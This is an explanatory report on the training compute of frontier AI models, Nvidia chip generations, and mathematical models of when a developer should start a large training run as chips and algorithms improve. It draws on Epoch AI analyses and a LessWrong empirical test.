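# Hardware generations and the timing of frontier AI training runs

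## Training compute, chip generations and the gap after GPT-4

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their AI models on clusters of specialised chips, many of them graphics processors (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training the largest models, known as frontier models, takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. Nvidia releases a new hardware generation roughly every two years, and each has done more arithmetic per dollar than the one before. A developer planning a very large run therefore has to choose between starting with the chips available today and waiting for the next generation to get a bigger run for the same money.

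The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing several-fold a year since 2020 when OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But for more than two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most of the leading models used only a little more computation than it had. Developers may have been waiting for better chips. They may also have been unable to get the chips or electricity they needed to start, or had both and used them for something else.

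### How to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed, in FLOP per second, has the unit FLOP/s. For a run on known hardware the sum is

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{run length}$$

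Peak speed is the manufacturer's maximum. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into training the model, after time lost to failures, restarts and waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Estimation*, the guide to a large public database of AI models maintained by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts utilisation at around 30 to 50% for large distributed runs. Training compute can also be estimated without hardware details. For a standard language model, it is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of words). Epoch AI prefers to count operations this way when it can, because utilisation usually has to be guessed.

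OpenAI published neither set of inputs for GPT-4. The public estimate goes back to Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis that drew on information gathered "from many sources". Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, repeated its main figures of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, gives a range of 20,000 to 25,000 chips across rumours and estimates.

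An A100 has a peak of about 3.14 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Taking 25,000 of them, a utilisation of one third and 95 days (8.2 million seconds):

$$25{,}000 \times 3.14\times10^{14} \times 0.33 \times 8.2\times10^{6} \approx 2.1\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Reaching the same total with 20,000 chips requires a utilisation of about 42%. Both utilisation rates are ordinary, so the total does not determine how many chips OpenAI used.

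Epoch AI uses the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, but its guide gives GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction. That range is probably too wide for GPT-4. As a rough check, the start-up Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes at least 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2.5, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. However, Inflection may have based its idea of GPT-4's size on the same rumours.

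A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16 bits (BF16 is the usual 16-bit format for training) or in 8 bits (FP8), which is faster but less precise. An H100, the chip that followed the A100, peaks at about 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. Patel and Nishball write that a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 31.5 times the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster, but they compare FP8 on the new chips with BF16 on the old ones. With BF16 on both, the ratio is about 16. Epoch AI's database does not correct for format, so it counts a FLOP in FP8 the same as a FLOP in BF16.

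In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of general data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. With the methods behind "reasoning" models, developers found that extra post-training could replace much of the pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates, from limited data, that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold this way and keep the same performance. A better model therefore no longer implies a larger training run, and GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute.

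### The chip generations

Four chip generations matter for the period from GPT-4 to late 2026. The table gives figures per GPU. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a board with two Blackwell GPUs and one CPU. Nvidia sells it mainly in the NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs with Nvidia's fastest links. In an H100 server, those links connect only eight GPUs.

| Chip (generation) | Announced | First volume shipments | Peak speed, BF16 (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Memory | Power |
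|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | 2020 | 0.31 | 40 or 80 GB | 400 W |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | late 2022 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 700 W |
| GB200, per GPU (Blackwell) | March 2024 | first half of 2025 | 2.5 | 186 GB | up to 1,200 W |
| Rubin | March 2025 | August–October 2026 | 4.0 | 288 GB | about 1,800 W |

The shipment dates in the first three rows are approximate because production ramps up over months. Rubin's date is firmer. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the platform was in full production, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that the quarter to 25 October was the first with production shipments. Anyone who decided to wait for Rubin when it was announced in March 2025 therefore faced a long wait of about nineteen months.

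Nvidia's published speeds for the GB200 and Rubin also can't be compared directly. Its product page gives a GB200 rack 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, but this assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros in the calculation. For Rubin, Nvidia publishes the "dense" speed, without sparsity, so comparing the two BF16 figures would make Rubin look slower. SemiAnalysis lists the dense speed of a GB200 GPU as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, half of Nvidia's figure, and 5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8.

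On the dense figures, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB200 GPU in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8 (17.5 against 5), so the value of waiting for Rubin depends heavily on whether a developer can train in the smaller formats. If a GB200 GPU draws 1,200 W and a Rubin GPU draws 1,800 W, speed per watt hardly improves in BF16 but more than doubles in FP8. These power figures are less certain than the speeds. The 1,200 W figure comes from Sun, a personal technical site, and 1,800 W is what Nvidia assumes for Rubin in a four-GPU configuration. AgentWiki lists a higher Rubin setting of about 2,300 W.

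Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, rises more slowly than chip speed because newer chips cost more. Nesov puts a complete H100 system, with networking and buildings, at about $45,000 per chip and a GB200 system at about $55,000 per GPU. The price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16 therefore fell from $45,000 to $22,000 in two years, an improvement of about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a similar average for spending on AI chips alone, 1.49× a year since 2023. But price-performance stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over most new spending.

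These numbers are small compared with the growth of training runs. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from longer runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by about 1.4× a year. Nesov estimates that the raw speed of the largest training systems rises about 3.55× a year between 2022 and 2026. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5×, but they cover different periods, so the close match is probably partly coincidence. Better performance per dollar contributes a factor of perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 to the 3.55× annual increase, and higher spending contributes the remaining factor of around 2.4.

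Hardware timing could still contribute to a slowdown. A developer that holds its budget back for the next chips delays both the extra spending and the gain in compute per dollar, so its training runs stay small while it waits.

### The size of the gap

"The gap after GPT-4" can mean several things, so it helps to define it as a ratio. Let *C* be a model's training compute in multiples of GPT-4's, and let *t* be the years between GPT-4's release and the model's. If compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4 onwards, then

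$$\text{gap} = \frac{5^{\,t}}{C}, \qquad \text{lag in years} = t - \log_5 C$$

A gap of 1 means that the model is on trend.

In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models from that period, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than 3× GPT-4's compute. At the trend rate of 5× per year, compute would have reached 5^2.5, or about 56×, GPT-4's level. That is at least 19 times what these models used, which put them about 1.8 years behind the trend. Epoch AI's explanation is that the trend describes the models with the most compute, which are often not the best ones.

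Measured by the largest model instead, the gap closed completely in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 22 times GPT-4, and the trend for that month is also about 22 times GPT-4. A month earlier the gap would have been about ninefold, because the largest model with an estimate on the list was still Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023, at 2.4 times GPT-4. The largest model grew little after Grok 3. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. By September 2025 the gap had reopened to a little over twofold.

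So on the same date the gap was about 2 for the largest model and at least 19 for a typical leading one. The first looks like a delay followed by a jump, which is the pattern that the arrival of new clusters would produce. The second looks like a lasting change in what developers did with their compute. (The split between "largest" and "best" is not clean either. Grok 4 was a contender for best model when it came out, and the word "most" in Epoch AI's claim has to cover it.)

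These ratios are less certain than they look. The 90% interval on the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year, and at 4× the September 2025 gap for a typical leading model falls from 19× to about 11×. GPT-4 was the largest model of its day, while the trend describes the top five models, so a line that starts from GPT-4 probably starts too high and overstates the later gaps.

The estimates for the leading models are also weak. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from their benchmark scores, a method with an average error of 2.2-fold in its own tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with anything from about half of GPT-4's compute to nearly five times as much. Epoch AI has two very different estimates for GPT-4.5. Its list, using benchmark scores, puts the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,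 three times GPT-4's compute. Its separate analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation in BF16 works out at 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, because inferring compute from benchmark scores gives too low a figure when a model scores poorly for its size.

### Why a large run comes late

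A developer that could start a run today may choose to wait because it expects later chips to provide more computation for the money. This can be sensible, for instance when price-performance is about to double.

Waiting for supply is different because the developer wants to start and has the money, but the chips, the building or the power has not arrived. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that a shortage of data-centre capacity and power was holding back the largest clusters, and that xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis for lack of other options. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Somala finds that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were memory supply and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit.

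A developer may also have enough compute for one giant run but use it for other things. Patel and Nishball thought that OpenAI had done this after GPT-4, putting most of its additional compute into smaller models that were cheaper to serve, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Experiments also take a large share. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, when it released a flagship with less training compute than GPT-4.5. By December 2025, at least one data center had the capacity for bigger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took.

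These cases can look identical from outside, with the same release date, chip and compute. Suppose a developer releases a model in February 2025 that was trained on H100s with ten times GPT-4's compute. On trend, a model of that size would have appeared in about August 2024, so this one is six months late. The developer may have turned down A100s in 2023 to wait for a better chip. It may have ordered H100s in 2023 and waited a year for a building with enough power. Or it may have had H100s running all along but used them for smaller models and experiments until autumn 2024. The release date is also a poor guide to when the run began, because the run itself and months of post-training and testing come in between.

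Telling these histories apart requires knowing when the chips reached the site and had power, whether the developer could have bought or rented others sooner, and what its existing chips were doing in the meantime. Even with this evidence, the categories overlap. Nobody leaves a working cluster idle, so a developer that chooses to wait for the next generation will use its existing chips for something else until then. A developer that skips the H100 to be early in the queue for the GB200 is at first waiting by choice, but if the GB200 ships late, it is then waiting for supply.

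## Models of when to start a run while chips improve steadily

A developer has a reason to delay a run only if later chips more than make up for the time lost. In December 1999, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues described the simplest version of this trade-off in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They worked out when a research group with a fixed budget should buy a computer for one large calculation. The paper is partly a joke ("slacking" means waiting), but its mathematics is sound, and later work on AI training runs arrives at the same threshold for waiting.

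### A calculation of fixed size

Suppose that a calculation would take *N* years on the best computer the group can afford today. If the group waits *s* years before buying, it gets a faster machine for the same money. Let *g* be the growth rate of speed per dollar, so that speed multiplies by *e^g* each year. Then

$$\text{time to finish} = s + N e^{-gs}$$

The first term is the wait and the second is the computing time on the newer machine. Waiting one day delays the start by a day and cuts the computing time by *gN* days. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish only if *gN* is greater than 1, that is, if the calculation would take longer than 1/*g* on today's machine. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed the common version of Moore's law, in which speed at a given price doubles every 18 months, so the threshold is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Any shorter calculation finishes earliest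 if it starts now.

For a longer calculation, setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

$$N e^{-gs} = \frac{1}{g}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{g}\ln(gN)$$

The left side of the first equation is the computing time on the new machine. A group that waits the optimal length of time therefore computes for exactly 26 months, however large the calculation is, and a larger calculation only lengthens the wait.

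Waiting saves little time near the threshold. Gottbrath and colleagues gave the example of a calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's hardware. The best plan is to wait 12 months and then compute for 26 months, which finishes about three months sooner than starting at once. For a 100-month calculation, the best wait is 35 months, which saves 39 months.

*Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy thesis written soon afterwards, cited the rule as a limit on what anyone should attempt with current machines. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation in physics and chemistry, recast it as a race between two research groups. One starts immediately on the most powerful computer available, and the other waits for a better one. The early starter finishes first on calculations shorter than 2.17 years, the same 26 months as in the original rule, but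 its rival can overtake it on longer ones. Frenkel warned that this threshold relies on the unrealistic assumption that nobody upgrades a computer after choosing it.

AI chips improve more slowly than this version of Moore's law. At the recent rate of 1.49× a year in performance per dollar, *g* is ln 1.49 = 0.40 and the threshold is 2.5 years. GPT-4's training took about 95 days. On the same hardware budget, a run would have to be nearly ten times as large before a developer could finish it sooner by waiting for better chips.

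### The largest run by a deadline

A bigger training run usually gives a better model, so AI developers rarely have a fixed amount of computation to complete. It is more natural to fix the date when the model must be ready and ask how to get the most training compute by then. The Epoch AI article *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) sets the problem up this way.

The developer has a fixed budget and a deadline *T*. It buys all its chips at a start time *S* and trains on them until the deadline. If *H(S)* is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time *S*, the compute per dollar is

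$$F(S) = H(S)\,(T-S), \qquad H(S) = H_0 e^{g_H S}$$

Here *g_H* is the growth rate of price-performance. Starting later raises *H(S)* but leaves less time to use the chips. Differentiating with respect to *S* gives

$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H(S)\,\big[g_H(T-S) - 1\big]$$

The best run length, *T* − *S*, is 1/*g_H*. A developer planning a longer run should start later, and one planning a shorter run should start earlier. For instance, delaying a five-year run by a month loses one sixtieth of the computing time, or 1.7%, so the delay is worthwhile if chips improve by more than 1.7% in that month.

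The best run length therefore takes the same form as the 1999 threshold. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g_H* about 0.281 and the best run length about 3.6 years. No frontier run has lasted nearly that long, so if better chips were the only reason to wait, developers should train for far longer than they do.

### Budgets, algorithms and chips added during a run

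A developer that waits gains more than better chips. Companies have been raising their training budgets much faster than price-performance has improved, so a developer that starts later can also spend more. Training methods improve too. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and researchers measure it by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance.

If the developer fixes its budget and algorithms at the start of the run, the growth rate of each adds to the hardware growth rate in the exponent, and the best run length is one over the sum. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.03 per year for budgets. For algorithms they used 0.541, from an earlier finding of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. The three rates sum to about 1.85, so the best run lasts a little over half a year.

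However, a developer doesn't have to commit all its money at the start. It can save the state of the run, connect newly bought chips and carry on. Let *I(t)* be the total budget available by time *t*, growing at a rate *g_I*. Compute by the deadline is then

$$F(S) = H(S)I(S)(T-S) + \int_S^T H(u)\,\dot I(u)\,(T-u)\,du$$

The first term comes from the chips bought at the start, and the integral adds those bought later, each batch running for the time that remains. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiated the sum, the budget terms cancelled and the best run length went back to 1/*g_H*, or 3.6 years. Starting early no longer means giving up future budget, because the developer can still spend that money when it arrives. The only drawback is that the money spent at the start buys older chips.

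In May 2026 they added a case credited to Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer can add chips but has to keep the training method it started with. Every chip added later then runs the old method. Let *g_S* be the rate of algorithmic progress and *r* the sum of *g_H* and *g_I*. The best run length *L* then satisfies

$$\frac{r+g_S}{r}\,g_H L + \frac{g_I\,g_S}{r^2}\,\big(e^{rL}-1\big) = 1$$

This has no simple solution, but solving it numerically gives about 10 months. The article's results are:

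| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |

(Parts of the article's text still mention a lower limit of 2.5 months, which seems to predate a correction in 2023.)

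In DeLorenzo's case, rising budgets matter again even though the developer can add chips. The best run lasts 1.2 years when only chips and algorithms improve, and 10.2 months when budgets grow too. When the budget grows quickly, most of the computing happens near the end of the run. Starting early therefore adds little compute, but it means all the later compute uses an older method.

Sevilla and colleagues think the real limits are shorter than these, which are based on smooth and predictable improvement. A developer unsure how fast things will improve has a reason not to commit its money to one long project. Long runs are also hard to operate, and the researchers cite the logbook of OPT, a language model from Meta, whose engineers could not train for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers because of failures that needed manual repair. Adding chips also has drawbacks, since a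 model laid out for one chip's memory and connections may run less efficiently on another.

### The limit at more recent rates

In July 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation in a short analysis by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman. They used the case with chips and algorithms. For algorithms they took an improvement of 3× a year, and for price-performance 1.35×. The best run length is then

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = \frac{1}{1.10 + 0.30} \approx 0.715\ \text{years} \approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

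Their 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit depends mostly on how fast training methods go out of date, because algorithms account for nearly four fifths of the sum in the denominator. The pace of chip improvement makes only a small difference. Across Epoch AI's interval for price-performance growth, 1.25× to 1.47× a year, the limit falls only from 9.1 months to 8.1, and the newer estimate of 1.49× gives 8.0 months. Across Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, 2× to 6× a year, the limit falls from about 12 months to under 6.

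Emberson and Edelman left out growing budgets because they believed developers could, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. This argument holds if chips are the only other thing improving, but DeLorenzo's later case shows that it fails once algorithms improve too. At 2025 rates, and with budgets growing 3.5× a year (Epoch AI's figure for training costs), his equation gives a best run length of about 6.4 months instead of 8.6.

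They then estimated when actual runs would reach the 8.6-month limit. The run length of frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). If that continues, runs will reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without the 1.4× from longer runs, compute growth would slow from the current 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

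Over a longer period and a wider set of models, run length has grown more slowly. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, found an increase of 1.2× a year since 2010. The individual entries in Epoch AI's table for that analysis make the forecast for 2027 look early. GPT-3, released in 2020, trained for 15 days, and Google's PaLM (2022) for 64. GPT-4 trained for 95 days. After that, the largest models with known run lengths stayed at about three months:

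| Model | Released | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days |

If run lengths had grown by 1.4× a year from GPT-4's, a run for a model released in February 2025 would have lasted about six months. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, the same growth rate reaches 8.6 months only in spring 2028, which is inside Epoch AI's interval but almost a year after its central date. Four models are a small sample, and some of the numbers are rough. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives Llama 3.1's run length as around two months instead of 89 days. It also says that runs rarely exceed six months in practice, because the chips and software risk becoming obsolete.

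### What a 90-day run loses

If training runs for the largest models typically last about 90 days, how much does a developer lose by training for that long instead of the best length, 8.6 months?

For a fixed deadline, a run of length *L* yields an amount proportional to *L e^(−gL)*, where *g* is now the sum of the growth rates. The first factor is the time spent computing. The second is the penalty for starting earlier, with worse chips and methods. Dividing by the yield at the best length, 1/*g*, gives

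$$\text{share of the best result} = gL\,e^{\,1-gL}$$

With the 2025 rates, *g* is 1.40 a year. Ninety days is 0.247 years, so *gL* is 0.345 and the share is 0.345 × *e*^0.655, or about 0.66. After adjusting for better methods, a 90-day run gets about two thirds of the compute that the same money could have bought by the same deadline.

The 90-day run gets about a third less effective compute than an 8.6-month run ending on the same date because it starts too late. In the 5.6 months between their start dates, chips improve by about 15% per dollar and training methods become about 1.7 times as efficient, which together give the later run a 1.9× advantage. But the earlier run lasts 2.9 times as long, so it ends up with 1.5 times as much effective compute.

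A 90-day run falls much further short of the best run when better chips are the only reason to wait. If chips improve 1.35× a year, the best run would last more than three years, and a 90-day run would get only about 19% as much compute.

These results depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the least certain number in the calculation. The estimate of 3× a year comes from data on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into one capability score for around 200 models, then separated the effect of more training compute from the effect of better software. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,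 a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16× to 60× a year, including post-training. It based this on the models that reached a given capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025.

The next table keeps price-performance at 1.35× a year and changes only the rate for algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Estimate from | Best run length | Share of the best result from 90 days |
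|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI, July 2025 | 8.6 months | 66% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 months | 84% |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 3.9 months | 97% |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 2.7 months | nearly 100% |

A 90-day run is too long only at the top of MIRI's range, and then by about a week. The threshold is about 43× a year, but it falls to about 12× if budgets also grow by 3.5× a year and the developer can't add chips during the run. It's doubtful that MIRI's rates apply to the largest runs, though, because they describe how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls. A developer trying to go beyond every existing model can't count on the same savings, because nobody has yet shown how to reach that level cheaply.

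Even if those rates did apply, they wouldn't be a reason to wait for chips, because better chips add only 0.3 to a sum that has to exceed 4 before 90 days is too long. Under steady progress, then, this model makes the 90-day runs of 2022 to 2025 too short, and for a given deadline it recommends starting them earlier. It gives no reason to delay them for better hardware. The fixed-size calculation agrees, since 90 days is far below its threshold of two and a half years. (Chips actually arrive in generations, which Sevilla and colleagues expected to shift the best length by only a few months.)

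### Renting chips, and using them again

All of this assumes that the developer buys its chips for one run and gets nothing from them afterwards. Short runs look wasteful under that assumption because the chips cost the same whether they are used for 90 days or a year.

A developer that rents pays for the time it uses. Training on 1,000 chips for 100 days then costs the same as training on 10,000 chips for 10 days, and the run length drops out of the formula. If a rental dollar buys an amount of compute *R(S)* at time *S*, and that amount grows at the rate *g*, the yield is

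$$F(S) = B\,R(S) = B\,R_0 e^{gS}$$

where *B* is the budget. This always increases with *S*, so the best plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number of chips. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that tested the Epoch AI model against past runs, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, drew the same conclusion and used it as an objection to the model. With rented chips, a 90-day run is too long. It loses about 7% compared with an instant run at the deadline if only chips improve, and 29% if training methods improve at 3× a year as well.

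Developers can shorten a frontier training run only so far, because training splits across many chips only up to a point and the supply of chips is limited. Finishing GPT-4's 95-day run in ten days would have taken around 200,000 A100s. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expected their model to fail for renters who need a small fraction of the available capacity, and reserved it for the largest runs. How far a large renter can shorten its run by renting more chips also depends on its contract, since a developer that must rent a whole cluster for several years is in much the same position as an owner.

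Ownership is also less rigid than the model assumes, because the owner can use the chips for something else or rent them out after a run. The LessWrong post notes that some of Epoch AI's cost estimates already allowed for this by charging a run for the fraction of two years that it occupied the chips. A 90-day run then costs about 12% of the purchase price, while the fixed-deadline model charges it the full price.

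The 12% figure is closer to how AI companies work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Before a final run, companies spend compute on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and models they never release. If the final run takes only a minority of the research compute, a developer has little reason to time its chip purchases around that run alone.

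This separates the decision to buy chips from the decision to start a run, which the model treats as one. Emberson and Edelman point out that whenever a developer buys chips, it misses out on better hardware. But once it has a cluster, the price of those chips no longer affects when a run should start. The timing should depend on how valuable the run is compared with the experiments or customer services it would displace. Neither formula above covers a developer that delays a run to wait for a cluster it has already ordered, because it has already spent the money.

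### Why the model needs a deadline

Without a deadline, the problem of getting the most compute per dollar has no solution, because the developer can always get more by finishing later. A model therefore has to limit or penalize delay, and the simplest way is to fix the end date.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that real developers can move their release dates, but argued that competition imposes a deadline anyway. Many companies start runs at different times, and among the models released in a given quarter, the one with the most compute will tend to come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Companies whose runs are much longer or shorter will fall behind, whether or not they calculated the best length. The argument assumes that the model with the most compute is also the most impressive, which was more plausible in 2022 than after the release of GPT-5.

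The LessWrong post defends only the limit, on different grounds. A developer that also cares about releasing early will choose a shorter run than the one that gets the most compute per dollar, so the model's best length is still a plausible maximum even if no developer aims for it. But this makes the model much less useful for explaining a delay, because a maximum can rule out a two-year run without helping a developer decide whether to release a model this year or next.

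If compute per dollar grows 1.35× to 1.49× a year, a developer that delays both the start and the release of a 90-day run by a year gets 35% to 49% more compute for the same money, plus any gains from better training methods. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the developer would lose in customers, revenue and research, which the fixed-deadline model leaves out. The fixed-size calculation counts delay, but only as time to be minimised, so it can't value a larger run.

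Sevilla later commented on the LessWrong post that, as he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. He still expected training runs to last no longer than roughly a year while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

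## Real training records and chips that improve in steps

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, the post that Sevilla was answering, compared the steady-improvement model with records of real training runs. It was written in a spring 2023 programme in which Epoch AI researchers mentored students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, and Sevilla gave feedback on it. Its author concluded that the model's limits on run length are plausible, but that developers don't choose run lengths the way the model assumes. The author was more than 95% confident of this for past runs and 85% confident that it would stay true.

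### A test on 95 training runs

The author merged several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs, then kept the 95 that had enough information. Most of the others had no recorded run length. For many of the 95, the author recalculated the compute and the cost. The new compute figures assume 30% utilisation, and the new cost figures are the number of chips multiplied by their purchase price. The cost comparisons leave out runs on Google's TPUs, which customers can rent but not buy.

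The model's limits on run length in this test were 42.6 months if only chips improve, 9.96 months for chips and algorithms, 9.12 months for chips and budgets, and 5.4 months for all three. The two limits that include algorithms are shorter than in the original article because the post used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, equivalent to about 2.5× a year instead of 1.7×. The longest run in the data, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the 5.4-month limit but not the other three.

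One run is weak evidence against a limit. This one exceeded the limit by only about 16 days, and its length of 4,320 hours is exactly 180 days, which looks like a rounded figure. It falls within the 6.5-month limit given by the original article's slower rate of algorithmic progress. The test also gives little support to the three surviving limits, since any theory in which runs last less than nine months would pass it.

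The author then tested whether developers behave as the model assumes. If they time their runs to get better hardware, they should train on recent chips. But the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old, which the author estimated roughly doubled the cost of computing speed compared with the best chip available. The lag was 2.53 years for runs longer than 100 hours and three years for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP.

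But a chip's age overstates how out of date it is. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 and its successor, the A100, in 2020, so a developer training on V100s in early 2020 was using Nvidia's newest generation even though it was almost three years old. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on the two-year-old A100, but the next generation, the H100, didn't ship until late that year. If developers always used the newest chip and a new one came out every three years, their chips would be about 18 months old on average. About one of the 2.54 years therefore probably reflects a real lag.

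The model also implies that longer runs use worse chips, because a longer run with the same deadline has to start earlier. The author found no such relationship in the full dataset, or within any single year except 2016, which had only four runs. This is evidence against the assumption that chips improve smoothly. It doesn't show whether developers time runs around chip releases, because developers who start in the same year mostly choose from the same chips. As the author pointed out, new chips come out every one to two years, so most runs end before a better chip appears, and starting a few weeks later would gain nothing.

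Longer runs got far more compute per dollar. Length accounted for about 85% of the variation in compute per dollar among runs longer than 100 hours, and about the same among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP. But the calculation charges every run the full purchase price of its chips, so doubling a run's length automatically doubles its compute per dollar. If each run were charged only for the time it used, most of the correlation would disappear. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for the author's view that developers could have got more for their money by training for longer and chose not to.

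The data are also weak evidence about frontier training. Most of the runs date from 2019 to 2022, and the post's category for large runs starts at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. A single A100 can do that much in about 12 days at 30% utilisation, and a research group with a job of that size will use whatever chips it has. The dataset contains few decisions by companies about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a cluster, which have much more reason to consider the next generation of chips.

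### What developers weigh instead

The author also emailed many AI researchers to ask how they choose run lengths. Many didn't reply, and many of those who did said they couldn't share the information. The most useful answers came from members of EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models. They said researchers don't plan around hardware and software progress in the way the model implies, because both are too hard to predict. Hardware is especially hard to forecast because chips improve in large jumps between generations.

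EleutherAI's members gave examples of changes during a run. New training methods can appear without warning, and a team may lengthen its run to switch to them. The members also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. That claim is second-hand, and according to the best-known public estimate, the whole run used A100s. EleutherAI's members are a small, self-selected group who trained much smaller models than GPT-4. Their answers are good evidence that the model doesn't describe ordinary research practice, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google.

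Sevilla's view that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release fits this account. His reply to the post also gave newer data showing that run lengths across notable models had grown by about 30% a year over a decade. At that rate, large runs would grow from about 90 days, the length of recent ones such as Llama 3's, to nine months by the end of the decade.

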